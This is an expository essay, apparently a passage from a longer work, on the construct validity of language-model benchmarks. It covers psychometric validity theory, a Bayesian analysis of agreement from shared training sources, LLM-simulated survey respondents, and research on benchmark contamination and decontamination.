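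Another of Campbell and Fiske's tables comes from an assessment of clinical psychologists, who were rated by staff, teammates and themselves. For "talkative", staff ratings correlated 0.82 with teammate ratings and 0.47 with self-ratings, and teammate ratings correlated 0.43 with self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske give several reasons why staff and teammates agreed most. Both groups saw the person from outside, each group's rating averaged three judges, and the staff could look at the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Such access is criterion contamination in the narrow sense, and we can't tell from the table how much of the 0.82 it accounts for.

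### Familiar passages and helpful clues

By 1995, many psychologists regarded construct validity as covering all the other kinds of validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) summarises Messick's own account and names two main threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct systematically affects the scores.

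Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance in a test correspond to deficiency and contamination in a criterion. For example, the forum's dislike of people who mention money adds construct-irrelevant variance to the model's answers and contaminates the labels.

Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. A history test written in needlessly hard prose is irrelevantly difficult for a poor reader who knows the history. Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format, such as JSON, that can itself be hard for a model. A test is irrelevantly easy when the wording of a question contains clues to its answer, or when some test-takers already know the material. Messick's examples include a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils know well and a sight-reading exercise that a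 musician has practised many times. A model that recalls a benchmark item has the same kind of advantage as that musician, and source conventions give it clues to the answer.

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. He therefore treats validity as a property of the inferences people draw from scores, not of the test itself. On this account, nobody can certify a benchmark once and for all. A score of 90% might support a claim about moral judgement for a model that has never seen the forum, but not for one trained on the forum's archive. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) also notes that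 many validity conditions depend partly on the test-taker.

Messick counts agreement as evidence for the construct only to the extent that other evidence makes rival explanations implausible. A developer who reports high agreement with forum labels, but not how much of the forum was in the model's training data, has not ruled out the most obvious rival explanation, which is that the agreement comes from training on the forum.

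### Agreement without cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), reject much of this theory as too concerned with evidence and correlation. They argue that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute produces the score, and spend less effort on how the score relates to other attributes.

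A model that has learned a source's habits can pass a correlational test and fail this causal one. In a changed version of the invented forum, the regulars have no prejudice about money, but people in the money stories really did behave worse than people in the other stories, without being ruder. A model learns from the forum's verdicts to answer "wrong" whenever a story mentions money. Its answers will correlate with both the forum's and the survey's wrongness labels, because both groups of readers noticed the bad behaviour. They won't correlate with either group's rudeness labels. As far as the table can show, the model has convergent and discriminant validity.

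If we edit one of the stories so that the storyteller repaid a loan on time instead of denying they ever borrowed the money, readers will change their verdict, but the model will still answer "wrong". Its answers correlated with wrongness in this collection only because the storytellers in quarrels about money happened to be the ones who tended to be wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl's approach could also catch this model, but only if the researcher thinks to include in the network an experiment that changes something and measures the effect. They count such experiments as evidence for or against a construct. Borsboom and colleagues define validity as the effect of the attribute on the score, so a researcher who hasn't examined that effect has not yet addressed validity.

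Their definition applies to the benchmark as well as to the model's answers. For the benchmark, the attribute is the model's ability and the result is its score. Suppose ten models' scores differ only because some read more of the forum than others. Then differences in ability did not cause the differences in score, so the benchmark doesn't measure the ability in this group, even if the ranking looks sensible.

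Benchmarks may also fail the requirement that the attribute exist. "Moral judgement", for example, may be a loose name for several abilities rather than one, in which case a score may not depend on any single ability.

The causal definition has its own weakness because it doesn't require the effect to be large. The model in the table has a weight of 0.2 on wrongness. If that weight reflects a causal effect, the model's score measures wrongness by this definition, even though the forum's convention influences the score far more. A researcher who has shown that wrongness affects the score still needs something like Campbell and Fiske's table to find out how much other factors affect it.

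### The argument in four premises

Messick recommends setting out the argument that leads from a score to its use, an approach he takes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. In Kane's example, a college uses a placement test to assign students to calculus or remedial algebra, and Kane identifies seven assumptions that the college has to defend. For a benchmark with human labels, the argument needs at least these four premises:

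1. The labels track the construct.
2. The model agrees with the labels.
3. The model would not agree with them this well if it lacked the ability.
4. The result carries over to the use people intend to make of the model.

If all four hold, there is good reason to believe that the model has the ability where people need it.

Researchers usually report the most about the second premise, since it is what the accuracy figure records. But only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

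The first and third premises can fail separately. In the earlier film review example, the labels were correct and a model that used only review length matched 85% of them, so the first premise held and the third failed. Checking the labels carefully would not have revealed this. The first can also fail while the third holds, as when the labels are poor but the model shares none of their faults.

The fourth premise can fail even when a model has the ability under the test's conditions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so solving them doesn't establish that a model can handle larger numbers. Similarly, a model might judge a quarrel well when one person gives a full account of it in a forum story, but do badly with a manager's brief notes on a complaint.

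A shared source mainly affects the third premise, because it can let a model agree closely with the labels without having the ability. Better labels or a larger test set from the same source won't rule this out.

### What a high score is worth

Bayes' rule makes the third premise quantitative. Write the belief that the model has the ability as odds, so that 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. On seeing high agreement, multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was on each hypothesis:

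new odds = old odds × P(high agreement | ability) / P(high agreement | no ability)

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model has the ability. A model with the ability would reach high agreement with probability 0.8, because label errors or unclear instructions would sometimes prevent it. If a shared source lets a model without the ability reach high agreement with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14, and seeing high agreement raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 53%. If a model without the ability would reach high agreement with probability only 0.1, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 89%.

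| P(high agreement) with the ability | P(high agreement) without it | Belief after high agreement | Belief after low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |

A shared source also makes low agreement less informative. In the first row, low agreement has probability 0.2 if the model has the ability and 0.3 if it doesn't, so observing it lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 40%. In the second row, low agreement lowers that probability to 18%.

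Making high agreement more likely for models with the ability hardly strengthens the evidence. If a model with the ability were certain to reach high agreement, and one without it still had a 0.7 chance, the belief that a model has the ability would rise only to 59%. Stronger evidence requires a lower chance of high agreement without the ability. Researchers can roughly estimate this chance by testing simple predictors that lack the ability by design, such as a program that sees only an item's length.

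Repeating the test helps only if the new result doesn't depend on the same shortcut. If a model passed one benchmark because it learned a forum's habits, it will almost certainly pass four more from the same forum, so those four results have likelihood ratios close to 1. Treating all five as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 1.14 five times, which would wrongly raise the belief from 50% to 66%. Two tests that really are independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise it from 50% to 98%. Cronbach and Meehl preferred varied predictions for the same reason.

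The calculation treats the ability as something a model either has or lacks, but most abilities come in degrees. It also takes invented probabilities as given. In practice, people will disagree about the second probability, particularly when the developer hasn't published the training data.

### People learn from a shared culture too

It may seem unfair to discount a model's agreement with the labels because it learned from the same source. People also learn right and wrong from parents, teachers, books and gossip. The forum's voters and the survey's respondents grew up in overlapping cultures and often read the same things. If learning from a common source made agreement worthless as evidence of moral judgment, it would be worthless for human judges too.

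The objection is right that a shared origin does not itself show that anything is wrong. The model's training is a problem only if what it learned doesn't work away from the source. Cronbach and Meehl take a distinction from Gulliksen, who considered pupils coached for an intelligence test. If the coaching also improves their schoolwork, the rise in their scores doesn't count against the test. If it improves only their test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training on a forum is a kind of coaching. If it also helps a model judge private letters and cases unlike any on the forum, the model has learned something about judging conduct. If it helps only with the forum's own stories, the model has learned only how people on the forum judge them.

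The third premise is also easier to defend when the test-taker is a typical person rather than a model. A survey respondent who has never visited the forum has no obvious way to match its verdicts except by judging the stories. A regular who had read a hundred thousand threads would raise the same doubt as the model, and a researcher would want to test that person's judgment on other material.

This answer does not resolve the whole objection. The forum, the survey respondents and the model's other training text may all share a habit from the wider culture, such as judging mothers more harshly than fathers for the same conduct. Agreement with a second label source from the same culture would then reflect that habit as well as the judgement, and the table of two constructs and two sources would not reveal the problem. Campbell and Fiske accept that independence is a matter of degree, and write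 that in practice perhaps all a researcher can hope for is evidence of variance specific to a trait beyond what the methods share. So agreement with two groups of Americans supports a claim about judging as Americans do, but more evidence is needed for a claim about right and wrong in general.

Contamination is harder even to define for rudeness, because what is rude depends partly on local custom, and so a community's habits may be part of the construct. Campbell and Fiske say that the line between trait and method depends on what the test's maker wants to measure. A benchmark maker therefore has to say whose standard of rudeness the benchmark is meant to measure before anyone can decide which habits are source conventions.

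### What benchmark makers do

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary into research on algorithmic fairness in 2021. They argued that computer systems are often meant to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as a person's risk of reoffending, and that some harms come from a mismatch between the construct and the way a system measures it. In several later papers, researchers asked the makers of language-model benchmarks to defend their measures in similar terms.

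A November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues shows how common the practice had become. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 papers and answered 21 questions about each. On a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed, the average chance-corrected agreement was only 0.524, so small differences between the review's percentages don't mean much.

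| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmark papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Each of these practices supports a different part of the argument. A definition specifies what the labels should track. A comparison with a more realistic setting bears on the fourth premise. Comparison with similar benchmarks is convergent evidence, but its strength depends on where those benchmarks got their data. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing ones. Two benchmarks built from the same data may agree for that reason, and such agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

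Even where benchmark makers gave definitions, 47.8% of those definitions were contested. In addition, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the whole range of relevant tasks and then sampling from it. They also advise measuring unrelated skills separately, so that a model's trouble with an output format doesn't lower its reasoning score.

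Although psychologists recommend using nomological networks to quantify construct validity, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them do so, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

Several researchers have since tried to apply the older methods to benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 of them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* proposes that benchmark makers start with a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities. For instance, they would define reasoning through a weighted set of tasks such as continuing a sequence and solving a syllogism, build a benchmark for each task, and check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. The paper also requires test items to be independent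 of the tested models, a condition that applies directly to shared sources.

These methods usually compare models, whereas the wrongness and rudeness table compares stories. They treat each model like a person in a psychological study, and its scores on many benchmarks like that person's test results. Kearns (2025) takes this approach in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. Psychologists often use latent factor models to find a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. Kearns found that when researchers apply this method to language models, the main hidden variable is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Computer scientists have instead predicted scores from size, but their methods don't account for measurement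 error.

Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences a set of capabilities, the capabilities influence the benchmark scores, and each score also contains error. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, it described the data better than the latent factor models did, after adjusting for each model's complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the size-based methods did.

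This is an advance on treating each score as an ability, and success on left-out benchmarks is the kind of prediction Cronbach and Meehl asked for. They doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but thought researchers could set limits on it. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, which suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

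Shared sources are still a problem for any method that uses only benchmark scores. Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements should improve the estimate of an ability even if each benchmark has problems. This works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. But if ten benchmarks take their labels from the same part of the web, and some models were trained on more of it than others, exposure to that material will raise all ten scores. In a statistical model fitted only to the scores, that exposure could then appear as a capability.

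## When the source itself is what one wants to predict

If a benchmark favours models trained on more of its source, whether that is a fault depends on what people want to conclude from the scores. Someone who wants to predict how a forum will vote next week has good reason to choose the model trained on the most data from that forum.

### One set of verdicts, three claims

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 quarrels from a forum, along with the verdict its users reached on each, and a model matches 850 of the verdicts. People could cite this result as evidence that the model recalls what the forum said, that it predicts what the forum would say, or that it judges conduct well.

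If the claim is that a model recalls the threads, the test should measure whether the model has read them. A lawyer who suspects a developer of copying the forum's archive, for example, would want to know this. The forum's habits are then a confound, because they could also explain the agreement. If users side with the storyteller in 70% of the threads, a model that has read none of them can match 700 of the 1,000 verdicts by always siding with the storyteller. A better test of recall would use threads in which the users voted against their usual habits.

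If the claim is that a model can predict how a forum will respond, then knowing the forum's habits is the ability being tested. If the regulars dislike people who mention money, a good forecaster has to know that, even if the dislike is unfair. The confound here is having already read the test threads, because a model can't have read next week's threads when it predicts them.

Remembered verdicts also confound the claim that a model can judge conduct, but the habits it learned from the source's users can support or weaken that claim. Users who condemn people for lying about a debt have a good reason, so a model that learned from them to look for lies has learned something about conduct, while one that learned to condemn any mention of money has not.

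| Claim | Having read the item with its answer | Having learned the source's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls what the forum said | The ability itself | Confound |
| Predicts what the forum would say | Confound | The ability itself |
| Judges conduct well | Confound | Help or confound, depending on the habit |
| Knows a fact | The ability itself | Confound |
| Forecasts a new survey result | Confound | The ability itself |

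Factual recall works like the claim about what the forum said. Nobody can work out the capital of Australia by reasoning, so a model that answers "Canberra" because it read an encyclopaedia knows the answer in the same way people do. A model that always names a country's largest city would get most capitals right without knowing them, but it would answer "Sydney" for Australia. The wording of the claim still matters, because a model that repeats an out-of-date encyclopaedia knows what is written there but not which city is the capital.

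Forecasting a survey is closer to forecasting the forum, since the forecaster needs to know how people tend to answer. Old results are legitimate evidence for forecasting the next poll on a familiar question, but they don't help much with a question nobody has asked. The survey firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents, tested simulated respondents built with language models. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the simulations came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. The web is full of earlier polls on presidential approval, which probably explains some of the difference.

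### Recall that passes for a forecast

People can easily mistake recall for prediction when they test a model on past events. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. When they gave it only the first half of each description and asked it to write the rest, it completed 344 word for word. When they also told it to ignore everything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330.

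Ludwig and colleagues say GPT-4o was accurate because it had probably trained on the bills. The exact completions are good evidence that it had, but the accuracy figures are very weak evidence. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

A test that overlaps with the training data can still be valid, depending on which texts the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, as Ludwig and colleagues explain. If researchers draw threads at random from a forum's complete archive, they will pick memorised threads about as often as these occur in the archive. The model's accuracy on the sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole archive. If they test it on every thread in the archive, they don't need to generalise. But neither result measures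 how well the model will do on next year's threads. For that, Ludwig and colleagues recommend a model whose developer published its weights before anyone wrote the test items. Researchers can also use documents that have stayed confidential.

### How many people a model is worth

When the aim is to predict, what a model learned in pretraining is an asset, and researchers can try to measure how large it is. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure called the equivalent sample size. It is the smallest number of cases on which a conventional algorithm has to train before it predicts at least as well as the language model:

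N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(model)

Here e(model) is the language model's average error on the task, and e(N) is the algorithm's expected error after training on N randomly chosen cases. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of a forum's new verdicts. A simple text classifier gets 68% after training on 100 of the forum's threads, 75% after 1,000, and first reaches 80% after 5,000. The model's equivalent sample size is then 5,000 threads, the number a researcher without the model would have to collect to predict as well with that classifier.

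Gao and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. They turn each person's survey record into a description in words, ask the model to predict one answer that they have left out, and average its errors over everyone in the survey.
2. They divide the same survey into blocks of N people, train the algorithm on one block, and test it on everybody outside that block. They repeat this for each block and average the errors. Doing so for many values of N gives a curve that normally falls as N grows.
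3. They find the smallest N at which the curve reaches the model's error.
4. Because both errors are estimates, they also calculate a cautious lower bound. Starting from the smallest N, they test whether the algorithm is still significantly worse than the model, and stop at the first N where they can't show that it is.

Running many tests usually raises the risk of a false result by chance, but the order of these tests prevents that as long as more data never makes the algorithm worse on average. The bound can be too high only if the procedure wrongly moves past the first size at which the algorithm has caught up, so the overall risk is at most the chance of that one mistake.

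Gao and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. The model was ChatGPT-4, whose training cutoff was April 2023, before the survey data came out in October 2024. The algorithms were a regression that penalises complexity and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Predicted answer | Model's error | Lower bound (95%), regression | Lower bound (95%), random forest |
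|---|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 676 people | 590 people |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean squared error, in dollars) | 20 | 17 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

The model was slightly more accurate on smoking than on home ownership. But on home ownership it did as well as an algorithm trained on at least 590 survey respondents, while on smoking Gao and colleagues couldn't show that it beat one trained on a single person. The error rate on smoking is probably low because, as with the bills, one answer is much more common than the other.

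The measure depends on the comparison algorithm as well as on the model, the prompt and the task. A better algorithm would need fewer people to match the language model, so the same model would appear to know less. Gao and colleagues also deliberately leave the model's training data out of the analysis. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it means the equivalent sample size can't support a claim about judgement. In the forum example, the classifier and the language model are both scored against the forum's verdicts. The classifier learns the dislike of money from its 5,000 threads just as the model did from the web, so the number 5,000 measures how much the model knows about the forum.

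### If the predictions are right, does the route matter?

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) recommends treating language models as powerful predictors of human responses under stated conditions. According to Madden, whether a model is merely repeating its training material matters for claims about new settings, particular groups or causes. It matters less for narrow predictions in familiar settings, provided researchers disclose the overlap with training data and the model also passes checks outside those settings.

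There is a good case for this view. A forum moderator who wants to know which threads will need extra staff tonight can compare each forecast with what happens. If the forecasts keep coming true, the moderator has little reason to care whether the model has learned about quarrels or only about the people who vote on them. Insurance companies and weather services also use forecasts they can't fully explain. For some questions about people, the predictions are quite good. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and used the interviews to simulate each of them. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Hewitt and colleagues had some success even in predicting the results of unpublished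 experiments.

But a good record has to measure the right thing. Hullman and colleagues also report that when Cui and colleagues compared language models with 156 published experiments, the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

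The record also covers only the conditions under which people compiled it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trained model can be expected to do well on new text that resembles its training text, but that this expectation doesn't extend to text that poses a similar task in different wording, and still less to a task that never occurred in training. Psychologists usually run an experiment because nobody has tried that situation before, and such situations give the least reason to expect a model to do well.

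A model can predict accurately without having learned what its accuracy suggests, as in an example that Ludwig and colleagues take from Vafa and others. Vafa and others trained a model on turn-by-turn records of New York taxi rides, and it predicted the next turn very accurately. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, it looked nothing like Manhattan. The false map is harmless if one only wants to predict the next turn on an ordinary ride, but not if one has to find a way around a closed street.

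The moderator's forecasts have the same weakness. They could fail if the forum changed its rules, if different people joined, or if the moderator started using the model to settle complaints between employees. In the first two cases the moderator would at least notice, because the votes would no longer match the forecasts. Employees' complaints aren't put to a vote, so the model could go on applying the forum's dislike of money for years without the moderator noticing.

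### Fresh answers from people each time

Schröder and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate models against human responses "for every new application". Hullman and colleagues reach a similar position on statistical grounds. They object to what they call validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a model agrees with people in one study and then use it in place of people in the next. Even very accurate predictions can lead to a wrong answer to a study's research question.

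Suppose survey respondents would condemn 50 of 100 male storytellers and 50 of 100 female storytellers. A model predicts 90% of the verdicts in each group correctly, but it wrongly predicts condemnation for ten men and acquittal for ten women, so it condemns 60 men and 40 women. A researcher who used the model instead of the respondents would report a 20-point gap between men and women where none exists. The model's overall condemnation rate would still match the respondents' rate of 50%.

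Errors of this kind occur in simulated surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with errors especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

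Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine the model with a smaller sample of people. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the researcher has the model predict the answers of people who have also answered for themselves, and then those of a much larger group who haven't. For an average, the estimate is

people's average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the larger group)

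The method chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose respondents condemn the storyteller in 51% of a small set of stories by men, and the model does so in 61% of the same stories and in 60% of a much larger set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 51 − (61 − 60) = 50%. The model condemns about ten points too often in both sets, so the error cancels. The method assumes that the two sets are alike and that the model didn't train on these particular answers, but the model need not be accurate or unbiased.

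So far the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 decisions by people. The combined data were no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have been, so the 100,000 predictions added at most as much as 1,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues concede that a researcher who has collected enough human answers to correct the model may be just as happy using those answers alone. For a low-stakes decision that is easy to reverse, such as which of ten questionnaire drafts to try first, Madden's approach makes more sense.

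*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, accepts them for finding the likely direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not as a replacement for a human sample. The best model had an overall score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for real answers from the same people. Pew goes further and rules out simulated public opinion in its own work, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

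The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because researchers need human answers even to calculate an equivalent sample size. Gao and colleagues could estimate that ChatGPT-4's knowledge was equivalent to a sample of hundreds of people on home ownership, and perhaps to none on smoking, only because the survey had asked real people about both. Success on one question did not guarantee success on the other, even with the same respondents, model and style of prompt. This is a strong argument for checking each new question against human answers, at least when a mistake would be serious.

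Who should supply the fresh answers depends on the claim. New votes from the forum's regulars are the right test of whether a model can predict the forum's votes, but testing whether it can judge conduct requires answers from people outside the forum.

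## Kinds of overlap, from copied test items to shared conventions

Deleting a benchmark's threads from the training data removes only some kinds of overlap, because a model can learn a forum's way of judging without having read those threads. The overlap can be as narrow as one copied story or as broad as the habits of everyone who votes on the forum.

### What training data and a test item can share

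Suppose a benchmark item is a forum story about a withdrawn wedding invitation, labelled "wrong" because most users condemned the storyteller. The table lists the kinds of overlap from narrowest to broadest.

| What is shared | Example | What a model can learn | Do gains reach unseen items? | Can text matching find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item text alone | A news site reprints the story without the verdict | The story's wording | Little gain to pass on | Yes |
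| Item with its label | An archive holds the whole thread | The verdict on this story | Little in pretraining, sometimes in later training | Yes, if the copy is nearly exact |
| Semantic duplicate | Someone retells the quarrel in other words and gets the same verdict | The verdict, and how to decide such cases | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Task format | Unrelated stories end with "wrong or not wrong?" | How to answer this type of question | Yes | No |
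| Community or annotator pool | The same users judge other quarrels | The users' habits | Probably, if the same people label them | No |
| Labelling process | The forum's rule is that the top comment decides | What the rule favours, such as early or funny comments | Probably, wherever the rule applies | No |

Experiments support the rows on copies, semantic duplicates and task format. The rows on communities and labelling processes extend those results by inference.

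Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, order kinds of contamination in a similar way, by the remedy that each one survives. Keeping a test set private stops a model from training on the items, but not on the published documents behind them. Their example is a private genetics benchmark written from case reports on the web. A model can know the answers from the reports, even though a search for the benchmark's questions will find nothing. The categories are hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used the scheme to classify what evaluation documents disclose, their median weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance that counts large disagreements more heavily) was only 0.21.

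### Copies with and without the answer

Researchers can measure the effect of copies by deliberately putting test items into the training data. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, did this with machine translation, where the item is a sentence to translate and the label is a reference translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They dropped the test examples that the training data already contained, about 10% of the total, and inserted the rest as source sentences alone, translations alone, or both together, in 1, 10 or 100 copies.

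Their main score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. Copies of both parts raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9. Either part alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Since the pairs might also have made the models better translators, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on a newer test set that they had not inserted. Average scores on the copied set rose by up to 26 points more than scores on the newer one, so most of the large gains didn't carry over to the newer set.

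At these model sizes, then, publishing the questions does much less damage if the answers stay private. This doesn't protect a benchmark made from forum threads, because each story and its verdict are on the same page.

The effect also depends on how often the copy appears in the training data and how much other text the model is trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training data 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and kept another 10,000 questions out.

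| Copies of each question | Accuracy, 124 million parameters | Accuracy, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 36 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many recent models are trained on at least ten times that, and the extra text can make a model forget copied test items. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies no longer had a detectable effect. They also inserted four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found, in another training run, that more repetitions had larger effects and that some forgetting followed.

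Forgetting probably reduces the influence of a forum's habits less than the influence of a single thread. A model may train on one thread a few times early on, but the habits appear in thousands of threads throughout training. Both Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies spread over all of training tended to have the strongest lasting effect.

A memorised answer may also be useless once the question changes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The models had to write out solutions instead of choosing among options. With 10 copies or fewer, they scored close to models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near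 the maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues either reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell to roughly zero.

The models that had seen no copies also scored roughly zero. Models this small could not do competition mathematics, so the copies had no existing ability to improve. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that memorisation and reasoning may interact in larger models in ways their experiment could not show.

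The comparison in Bordt and colleagues has a different limitation. They measured how much better a model did on copied questions than on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, so any gain from the copies that was common to both groups would have cancelled out. To detect such a gain, researchers need to compare the model with one that trained on none of the benchmark.

### Searching for duplicates in Olmo 3

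Developers try to prevent these effects through decontamination, which means removing training texts that overlap with test items. Most of the methods they disclose match strings. GPT-3's developers, for instance, looked for matching runs of 13 consecutive words (13-grams). A reworded problem may share no such run with the original. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes using string matching to remove MATH benchmark problems from one training set, but notes that rephrased problems posted online are hard to detect.

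Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for what such filters miss. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even though the wording differs. They searched the training data that AI2 publishes for its model Olmo 3, covering a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the data from later training stages.

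It had two steps. First, a separate model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For each test item, Spiesberger and colleagues kept the 0.1% of training texts most similar to it, then took either the top 100 or a random 100 of these. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each training text duplicated the test item, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs it flagged. These judgments were necessary because similar texts often pose different problems. Even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60% to 85% of the pairs were duplicates.

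They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners, and for 75.9% of items in CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. They found none for the murder mysteries in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

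Standard filters would have caught few of the duplicates. The table shows the share of confirmed duplicate pairs each method removed when Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced it.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: matching 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
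| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages may understate how well the filters work on raw text. The Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed some of the easily matched pairs before the search.

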